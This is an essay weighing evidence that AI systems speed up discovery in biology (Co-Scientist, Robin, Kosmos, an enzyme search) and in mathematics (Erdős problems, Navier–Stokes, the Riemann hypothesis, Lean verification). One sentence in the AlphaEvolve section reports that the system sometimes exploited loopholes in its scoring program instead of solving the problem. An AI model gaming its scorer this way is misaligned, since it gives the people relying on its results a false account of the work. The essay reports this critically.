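Before publishing their finding, the researchers gave the question to Co-Scientist, which proposed the same mechanism. It could not have copied the answer from the unpublished papers, but it had access to earlier research, and Gottweis and Natarajan credit the result partly to decades of open-access literature on the subject. Part of the answer had already been published in 2023, when members of the London group reported that cf-PICIs take their tails from phages.

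Google illustrated the result with two timelines, one for the London experiments and one for Co-Scientist. Comparisons like this led to the claim that AI did in hours what had taken scientists years, although Co-Scientist only produced the idea. The scientists spent those years on the whole project, including the experiments that proved the idea right, which were necessary to publish the finding in *Cell*.

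Suppose a five-year project consists of six months of thinking, two years of testing wrong ideas, and two and a half years of testing the right one. If AI replaces only the thinking, the project takes four and a half years, which is about 1.1 times as fast. If the AI also ranks the right idea first and the scientists trust it enough to test that idea first, the project takes two and a half years, which is twice as fast. The larger gain therefore depends on both the AI's ranking and the scientists' willingness to trust it before they know the answer. The London researchers could recognise the correct hypothesis at once because they had already proved it.

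### Robin and the search for an eye drug

Robin covers more of the research process than Co-Scientist because it also analyses experimental data and uses the results to make new proposals. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a preprint released a year before the *Nature* paper, describes the system's first project. The researchers gave the system the name of a disease as input: dry age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision and has few treatments.

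A literature agent called Crow read 151 papers, and Robin proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, with a laboratory test for each. An LLM compared the ten in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked mechanism involved a layer of cells behind the retina that swallow and digest worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells. The layer does this less well in people with the disease, so a drug that makes its cells swallow more might help.

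Robin then used about 400 papers to propose 30 existing drugs, and a second agent, Falcon, wrote a report on each. The LLM compared the drugs in 300 of the 435 possible pairs, chosen at random, and a statistical model similar to Elo turned the results into a ranking. According to the preprint, the researchers tested the top five. They gave each drug to a standard line of retinal cells for an hour, added beads that glow after a cell swallows them, and measured the glow after three hours.

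A third agent, Finch, analysed the measurements and found that Y-27632, a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells swallow more. Robin suggested checking which genes the cells had switched on, and this follow-up experiment showed three times the usual activity in ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. Robin also used the first results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

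It is unclear how many drugs the first round included. FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives the number as ten, not five. The preprint's list of doses contains 20 treatments, which would fit ten in each round.

| Test | Proposals | Who chose | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | At least 3 new drugs | Oncologists | Cells at different doses | Drugs inhibited cancer cells |
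| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 targets | Researchers working with the system | Untreated fibrosis and a known inhibitor | Less fibrosis in organoids |
| Co-Scientist, gene transfer | The London group's mechanism | Researchers who knew the answer | Their unpublished experiments | Same mechanism |
| Robin, round 1 | 30 drugs | Robin's ranking; researchers tested the top 5 (or 10) | Solvent alone | Y-27632 worked |
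| Robin, round 2 | A new list of drugs | Robin proposed them; researchers tested 10 | Solvent alone and Y-27632 | Ripasudil worked best |

### How strong the ripasudil result is

Finch calculated that cells given ripasudil swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated cells. A human scientist who analysed the same experiment also found an increase, but only to 1.75 times as much. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar except for a correction for background glow, which made little difference and so does not explain the gap. The preprint gives the larger figure in the text and the smaller one in brackets.

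The claim that ripasudil works better than Y-27632 also needs a fairer test. The researchers tested each drug at the highest dose they found in the literature, which was 100 micromolar for ripasudil but only 20 micromolar for Y-27632. They acknowledge that a definitive comparison would require other doses and longer treatment.

The beads are a further weakness. Robin had suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, the material they have to clear in the eye. The researchers changed this design and used beads because they were available. This is a normal compromise in a first experiment, but a cell that swallows more beads won't necessarily swallow more of those fragments.

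Other scientists questioned whether the idea was new. In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Tran mentions earlier work that proposed ROCK blockers for macular degeneration. Tran also quotes Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who thought FutureHouse would readily admit that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. Ghareeb and colleagues themselves traced the suggestion to use Y-27632 to a single paper, which had shown that it helps weak retinal cells from human donors engulf more material.

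FutureHouse replied that, as far as it knew, nobody had proposed ROCK blockers for the dry form of the disease. Earlier proposals concerned the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow, and other eye diseases. Andrew White, one of FutureHouse's founders, said complaints that the idea was obvious in retrospect suggested that people believed it. FutureHouse also said that the discovery was not as bold as some of the moves AI has made in Go, and that the drug needed more testing.

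Both sides may be right, because researchers can know every part of an idea for years without anyone putting the parts together. Ghareeb and colleagues point out that scientists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib worked by 2010 but discovered only ten years later, by screening many drugs, that it could protect hearing. An AI that found such connections soon after the relevant papers appeared could save years, even if every connection looked obvious afterwards. To show this, developers would need to run a system on papers published up to a certain date and count the later discoveries it predicts and the false leads it produces.

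The paper in *Nature* puts more weight on another drug, KL001, which affects the cells' daily rhythm. Rodriques and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed this mechanism before, and that the published work includes tests on retinal cells from human donors. KL001 therefore has a better claim to novelty than ripasudil. But nobody has given KL001 to a person, so doctors lack the safety knowledge that is the main advantage of reusing an existing drug.

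FutureHouse also says a small team went from the idea of building Robin to submitting the preprint in two and a half months, which is quick for a project that included both software and laboratory work. No comparison team looked for a drug without Robin, so the speedup is unknown. Part of the time was also fixed, because the cells had to grow until they covered the dish and then stay there for another seven days before each test.

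### Kosmos and six months of work in a day

Edison Scientific, whose researchers include several of Robin's developers, makes a much more precise claim about speed for its system Kosmos. Kosmos, which does no laboratory work, takes a data set and a question from a scientist and runs for up to 12 hours. In an average run, its agents read about 1,500 papers and write 42,000 lines of code. They record their findings in a shared store, which Kosmos uses to choose the next tasks.

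Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Kosmos* that one full run of the system does the equivalent of about six months of a scientist's research. They asked seven academic groups that had tried Kosmos on their own data how long the same findings would have taken them. The average answer was 6.14 months (standard deviation 2.49). The researchers assumed 174 working hours a month, which makes this 1,068 hours of work in 12 hours, or 89 times as fast.

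The groups gave these estimates after seeing the results, and scientists from several of them are co-authors of the paper. The researchers also made a second estimate by counting tasks. They assumed that a person needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for each data analysis, of which Kosmos does about 166 in a run:

**(1,500 × 0.25 hours + 166 × 2 hours) ÷ 174 hours = 4.1 months**

This estimate doesn't rely on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken, but it assumes that a person would do everything Kosmos does. An expert in the field might read 150 papers, not 1,500, which would lower the estimate to 2.1 months. She might also skip analyses that she could see were pointless.

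Neither estimate includes the time needed to check the results. To measure accuracy, the researchers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to verify them without seeing Kosmos's sources. The scientists judged 79.4 percent of the statements to be accurate. The published percentages imply the following numbers of statements:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
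| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least accurate on interpretations, the statements most likely to contain a discovery. The sample was small, so the true share of accurate interpretations could plausibly be from about 36 to 77 percent. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the errors to the way Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. They also warn that it makes excessively strong claims and that separate runs on the same question may produce different findings.

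In their account, a report contains three or four findings, each based on about 25 claims. At the measured accuracy, about five claims in each finding would be wrong, and the scientist wouldn't know which. Each finding also draws on eight or nine agent tasks, so if checking one task takes two hours, checking a whole report takes 48 to 72 hours. Adding 60 hours of checking to the 12-hour run would reduce the speedup from 89-fold to about 15-fold. That would still be a very large gain on the analysis if the groups' estimates were right.

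The paper presents seven findings from Kosmos, three of which reproduced results that scientists had already obtained. In one, Kosmos analysed unpublished measurements from the brains of cooled mice and identified the same main change in metabolism as the scientists had. Its estimates for individual substances almost exactly matched theirs, which is good evidence that it can analyse data competently. It also tried to rule out an alternative explanation, but the data couldn't settle the question.

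The most ambitious of the four new findings concerns a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Kosmos found that a group of genes became less active in ageing nerve cells there. These genes help keep a certain fat on the inside of the cell's outer membrane. Kosmos proposed that when they become less active, the fat appears on the outside, where it signals immune cells to eat the nerve cell. The researchers found a weaker version of the same pattern in another group's mouse data and a similar pattern in human data. They did not test whether restoring the genes' activity would protect the cells.

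The data for this finding came from mice up to 28 months old. If a project takes 28 months to raise mice and six months to analyse the data, cutting the analysis to one day makes the project about 1.2 times as fast. Kosmos would save a larger share of the time on projects using data that laboratories have already collected but never fully analysed.

### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

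In September 2026 Anthropic announced the discovery of a new enzyme system at its new biology laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Claude found the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the agents found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study, work that would take an expert weeks or months.

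One agent noticed short, repeated pieces of DNA in phages. The repeats lay next to two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, and Anthropic named it ART. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the identification of the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in comments that Anthropic released. Human scientists carried out the first experiments, which suggest that ART might be programmable like CRISPR. Nobody knows what it does. Anthropic published the work as a preprint.

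Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The company said Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein as parts of a larger system. Amodei also noted that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

Days later, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen questioned the claim that Claude had made the discovery on its own. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a *New York Times* report published in *The Irish Times*.

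The group's use of Claude does not prove that its results reached the agents in Anthropic's search. They could have if Anthropic had trained a later model on the group's conversations, and Claude may then have recognised the system from other people's work. If the results did not reach the agents, Claude would deserve credit for the search, but a human group had already made the discovery, as with Co-Scientist's independent finding in London.

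The 21 hours cover only the search, so they are best compared with the weeks or months that an expert would supposedly need to sort through the same genes. That figure is an estimate, since no expert was timed doing the search. Finding out what ART does, and whether it can edit genes, could take far longer, as it did for CRISPR.

### Whether a high ranking predicts success

Google's survey found that scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test. More hypotheses from an AI are therefore of little use to them unless the AI can also identify which ones are likely to work.

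*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this question, compared AI judges with human experts. The team had 26 LLMs and AI research tools propose hypotheses based on recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. The preprints' authors, 6,749 scientists in all, rated hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they would be to adopt them. Three AI judges received the same instructions and nine-point scale.

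The AI judges' scores correlated only weakly with the scientists' ratings. The correlation was never higher than 0.35, so the scores accounted for at most about 12 percent of the variation in the human ratings. The AI judges also scored most hypotheses slightly above the middle of the scale. When Bao and colleagues encouraged them to use extreme scores, the standard deviation rose by only 0.33 points. Scores this similar are of little help to a laboratory that can test only a few hypotheses.

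A tournament might work better, because it makes the judge choose between two ideas. Bao and colleagues found that automatic methods did little better than chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. But those methods scored each hypothesis separately, whereas the judges in Co-Scientist and Robin compare two directly. In Robin's case, an average of 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as chance would produce. Some agreement was to be expected, because FutureHouse had based the judge's instructions on experts' own comparisons.

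Bao and colleagues also found that AI judges can learn from experts. After they trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, it correctly predicted which of two biology hypotheses was more novel 69 percent of the time. For comparison, human reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61 percent of the time, but that was a different task, so the figures don't prove that the model judges better than a person.

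Agreement with experts is also an imperfect goal, because the experts could be wrong. The scientists in the study preferred hypotheses that resembled their own and valued a high probability of being true over novelty. A model trained to match their preferences might reject the surprising ideas that lead to major discoveries. A related weakness is that all the LLMs proposed "no effect" hypotheses less often than humans did. These hypotheses are rarely exciting, but confirming one can save other laboratories from pursuing a false lead.

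A laboratory must test both high-ranked and low-ranked hypotheses to find out whether the high-ranked ones are more likely to be true. FutureHouse tested only the drugs Robin ranked highest in the first round, so the hits don't show whether low-ranked drugs would have done worse. In protein design, where testing is cheaper, the designs Claude ranked highest bound their targets more often than its designs did on average. But that ranking relied on models trained to predict protein structures, and no comparable model exists for predicting whether a drug will slow the loss of sight.

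### Outside users and tests in patients

Google DeepMind says researchers at more than 100 institutions helped it develop and test Co-Scientist. It has also given early versions to companies, including the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo, and to US national laboratories. In May 2026 it announced that individual researchers could sign up for access. Their experience would be more informative than the developers' own tests because they can report failures as well as successes, but most accounts so far have come from Google.

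Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026), for example, describes how Filippo Menolascina used Co-Scientist to look for drug combinations and to help explain why the approved drug resmetirom benefits only some patients. Explaining this difference is a good use for such a system because doctors could test an answer on patients who already take the drug. Like any case report, however, this success story on the developer's website is subject to selection bias.

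The published drug tests of Co-Scientist and Robin used only cells and organoids. According to *Nature*'s press release, the treatments would still need preclinical tests, which usually include animals, and then clinical trials. Ripasudil might get through some of these stages faster than a new compound because doctors already use it in the eye. But dry macular degeneration usually worsens over years, so a trial would have to follow patients for a long time to find out whether the drug slows it.

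## AI in research mathematics

Mathematics is an especially clear test of whether AI can speed up discovery. Mathematicians show that an idea is right with a proof, an argument in which every step follows from earlier ones, so they do not have to grow cells or follow patients for years. A proof's correctness also does not depend on what experts or AI judges think of it, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language.

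Computers have proved theorems since the 1950s. According to *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), the first AI program, the Logic Theorist, proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. In 2024, AI developers still tested their systems mainly on competition problems for school students. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Such models had struggled with elementary mathematics a year earlier, according to Scientific American. A month before the result, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that Olympiad problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

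Competition problems have known solutions, so solving them adds nothing to mathematics. The same is true of FrontierMath, a harder set of problems that the research organisation Epoch AI compiled with funding from OpenAI. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Evidence on mathematical discovery therefore has to come from mathematicians' own work and from previously unsolved problems.

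### What a proof assistant can check

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formally written proof. The most widely used is Lean, which comes with Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have translated into Lean. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results, so an LLM can make thousands of mistakes while searching for a proof without making the final proof wrong.

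But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement in the file. Suppose someone trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The statement is then trivial, because any even number *n* is the sum of 1 and *n* − 1. Lean would accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproved.

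The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things to check before relying on a Lean proof: that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and that independent checking programs accept the proof. A proof that passes all four checks is very unlikely to contain a logical error, but it may still be unoriginal, unimportant or impossible for a human to follow.

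### AI as an assistant

In October 2025 Tao thought AI could help mathematicians most by speeding up tedious tasks such as literature searches, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A keyword search often misses a theorem that specialists in another field have published under a different name, but an LLM can recognise that it is the same theorem. This could save a mathematician weeks of work on a problem already solved, but Tao gave no figure for the time saved and nobody has measured it.

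In OpenAI's November 2025 case reports, Timothy Gowers estimated that GPT-5 had saved him an hour or more on proofs, but he did not time himself on similar proofs without AI.

That month Tao and colleagues also published tests of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve has an LLM write programs that construct a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of shapes packed into a small space. A scoring program rates each object, the LLM modifies the best programs, and the cycle repeats. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. The team said preparing a problem usually took at most a few hours and would have taken much longer with traditional methods, but it did not run that comparison. The approach works only when a computer can score the answers, and AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring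 instead of solving the problem.

The largest claimed saving is in translating proofs into Lean. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate and verify a long proof about fluids. A reader commenting on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cited an estimate that people would need 132,800 hours to do the same job, or about 66 years of full-time work for one person. The reader put the cost of the AI's computing at $1 million to $2 million, equivalent to about 10,000 hours of a mathematician's pay. If both estimates are right, AI did the translation for roughly a thirteenth of the cost. However, as with the "billion years" of work attributed to AlphaFold, nobody would have paid people to do it all by hand.

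There is better evidence that AI can translate proofs into Lean than that it speeds up the work. A public benchmark from Lean's developers collects difficult theorems, most of which already have a proof in ordinary language, and automatically checks the submitted Lean code. Axiom Prover leads the benchmark's leaderboard with 264 solved problems. The benchmark doesn't record how long a human would have needed.

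### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online and marks each one as solved or open. The list is a convenient test for AI because the problems are usually short to state and many are still open. But they vary enormously in difficulty. Experts have failed for decades to solve some of them, while others may have remained open because few people tried them.

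In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", because "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed, and OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake. GPT-5 had succeeded at literature search, but the episode also showed that people can overestimate an AI's creativity when they rely on a list of open problems.

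The next major claim was for a new result. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof found by an unreleased model. The company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof inspired further work by others. A rediscovered old result would have been less likely to do so.

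In September 2026 Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 open Erdős problems. On a fixed budget it solved two, or 3 percent. Over all attempts it reportedly solved five, at a computing cost of more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solution. This is one of the few tests in which the testers chose the problems beforehand and counted the failures. Even a 3 percent success rate would have been remarkable in 2024, but a mathematician who gave the model a problem from the list would usually have got no solution.

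### First Proof and ten results from Astra

First Proof, a test from February 2026, used ten problems that leading mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published, so that the solutions would not already be in the literature. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that an internal model attempted all ten. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them.

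After experts reviewed its model's attempts at the First Proof problems, OpenAI believed that at least five were probably correct. It had also been confident about a sixth until mathematicians examined it. The models of that time could therefore produce research-level proofs, but even their developers could not reliably tell which ones were right. First Proof did not compare the time the model took with the time the mathematicians had spent.

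On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results from a then-unreleased version of Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That is about $200 each, less than a two-hundredth of the cost per solution in Epoch's test. The problems and prices differed, but much of the gap could come from whether failed attempts were counted. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

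All ten results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said no one had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Experts who read the nearly 250-page document told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. So people had been making progress on those two problems, and their work accounted for part of what looked like a sudden advance by AI. The Lean proofs could not have revealed this, because Lean does not check where ideas came from.

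### The Navier–Stokes problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to another, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Mathematicians did not know whether the speed of a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time.

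According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth fluid flow can break down. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, becoming ever smaller and faster while its total energy stays finite. The official problem allows an outside force in a disproof, but a breakdown without one would be a stronger result.

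OpenAI began the work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. For each open problem, it asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. About 100 agents first solved a related problem for fluids without friction in around 50 hours. The company then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and found the answer 88 hours after the start.

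Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours did up to 880,000 hours of work, and nobody knows how many hours mathematicians spent on the problem in the 90 years it had been open, so comparing 88 hours with 90 years doesn't show how much faster the agents were. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, including what mathematicians had published on the subject. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion used for Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million.

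Human mathematicians were also close to an answer. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had seen that the outside force might make the equations break down. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took up this approach with the help of LLMs. In August 2026 they proved a breakdown for fluids without friction, a key step towards the full problem, according to Scientific American. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If Buckmaster and Alpöge would have finished within a year or two, OpenAI's agents brought the discovery forward by that much rather than by decades. Since the pair also used AI, this comparison understates what AI contributed.

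Mathematicians have found no fatal error in the proof, but on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The paper may therefore contain an argument that no computer has checked. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported that the Clay Institute said the problem was "apparently" solved and that the proof needed examination.

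### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One fixed procedure produced most of the results, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions, including one of the most important results.

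Counting manuscripts is a poor way to count discoveries, because a family can contain several proofs of one result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27 percent. That is about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems attempted. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each full solution took about 51 hours of ChatGPT Pro, not three. That is still very little computing time for a research problem, if the proofs are correct.

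About 42 percent of the main results, or roughly 156, came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Somebody has to read the proofs of the other 216 or so, and OpenAI warned that some of these might have problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said he would treat claims produced from a single prompt as unverified (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

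The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The withdrawals were due to a sign error that invalidated the argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but nobody had read most of the manuscripts by then. Corrections are also common in mathematics written by humans.

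Errors can spread when manuscripts rely on one another. One manuscript claims to settle a famous question about whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results in the release, which nobody had confirmed. If each of the three independently had a 90 percent chance of being correct, the full proof would have only a 73 percent chance of being sound.

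The most important result that experts have since examined concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which predicts where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Each position has a coordinate called the real part, which should be exactly 1/2 for the zeros the hypothesis covers. Mathematicians already knew that this coordinate lies between 0 and 1, but had ruled out only a thin, narrowing slice of that range. OpenAI's model proved that it is never above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

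This result limits how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from the predicted number. Ignoring smaller factors, the difference is at most *x* to the power 7/8, while the full hypothesis would reduce this to the square root of *x*. For *x* = 10¹⁶, the limits are 10¹⁴ and 10⁸, so the full hypothesis gives a limit a million times smaller. Even so, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined anyone would prove the weaker result without also proving the full hypothesis. Two weeks after the release, human experts had worked through the argument, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

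### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no readable proof, because Claude's attempts at one ran to more than 250,000 pages. OpenAI's October results had mostly come from simple prompts, whereas Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes repeated attempts in which Alpöge's expertise played a major role.

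Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas he understood in a simpler setting. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of an important chain of mathematical transformations. In a letter quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the work began in earnest on 6 October and reached the proof on 16 November, about six weeks later.

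The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the formal statement and the proof were correct. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it long before, so Alpöge could not have substituted an easier one. Dozens of people compiled the code. Sutherland checked the proof himself and found that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported. One independent program checked the exported proof in under 28 minutes, and another took just over three minutes.

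This is a far better check than most long human proofs receive, but a mathematician reading ten pages an hour would need more than 12 years of full-time work to read Claude's 250,000 pages. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof a great deal, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft explanation. The Clay Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards a prize.

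A rival human proof may eventually help show how much time AI saved. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He says it is far from ready and has problems. If he can repair it within two years, AI brought the result forward by about that long; otherwise, the saving could be decades. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

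### Checking and understanding

Referees traditionally check whether a proof is correct, whether it is new, whether it cites earlier work and whether it matters. Lean can do most of the first check, provided that somebody checks the statement, but people still have to do the others. The number of papers to referee was already rising before OpenAI's October release. If two experts each spent a week on the main result of every family in that release without a complete Lean proof, the work would take more than eight person-years.

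OpenAI instead put the manuscripts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where it records corrections as new versions. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel has not endorsed the findings. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the proofs. Without the rest, outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the model received.

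On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical foundation. This is one part of another Millennium problem. On 10 November a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the question. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI had not released the written proof, so people outside the company could not read the argument.

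The table shows how far checking and understanding had progressed by late November 2026.

| Result | Announced | Formal check | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 8 September | Lean proof complete | Written paper differs from the code |
| No zeros of the zeta function with real part above 7/8 | 6 October | Lean proof complete | Experts have worked through it |
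| Yang–Mills theory, existence | 26 October | Lean proof complete, statement checked by committee | Written proof not released |
| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | Depends on a numerical certificate not yet released | 79-page paper available |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Lean proof complete, statement checked by outsiders | Draft explanation only |

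Mathematicians can use a result before they understand its proof. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his work by removing technical difficulties. He also said that nobody had checked the proof and that he did not know whether anyone understood it (relayed in 72news.ru's *FT*, 2026). If the proof is wrong, Kim may have to deal with those difficulties after all.

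### Acceleration, harvest or a new bottleneck

Until mid-2026, there was good reason to think that AI's successes came mostly from neglected problems. The "solutions" of October 2025 came from old papers, many Erdős problems had received little attention, and companies could choose which successes to publish. This explanation does not fit the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had tried to prove. James Maynard, a number theorist at the University of Oxford, was 98 or 99 percent sure that the proof was correct, according to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

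More plausibly, AI is combining ideas that people had developed but lacked the time or breadth of knowledge to combine themselves. The Yang–Mills proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that the Riemann proof contains basically all the number theory of the past 50 years. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London considers that proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built.

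AI would still speed up mathematics by combining existing ideas, since most human mathematics does the same. But progress could slow once AI has used up the combinations within reach. Witten knows of no comparable groundwork for the remaining part of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because they expect its proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Alpöge's proof may well contain such a connection, but other mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can tell whether it does.

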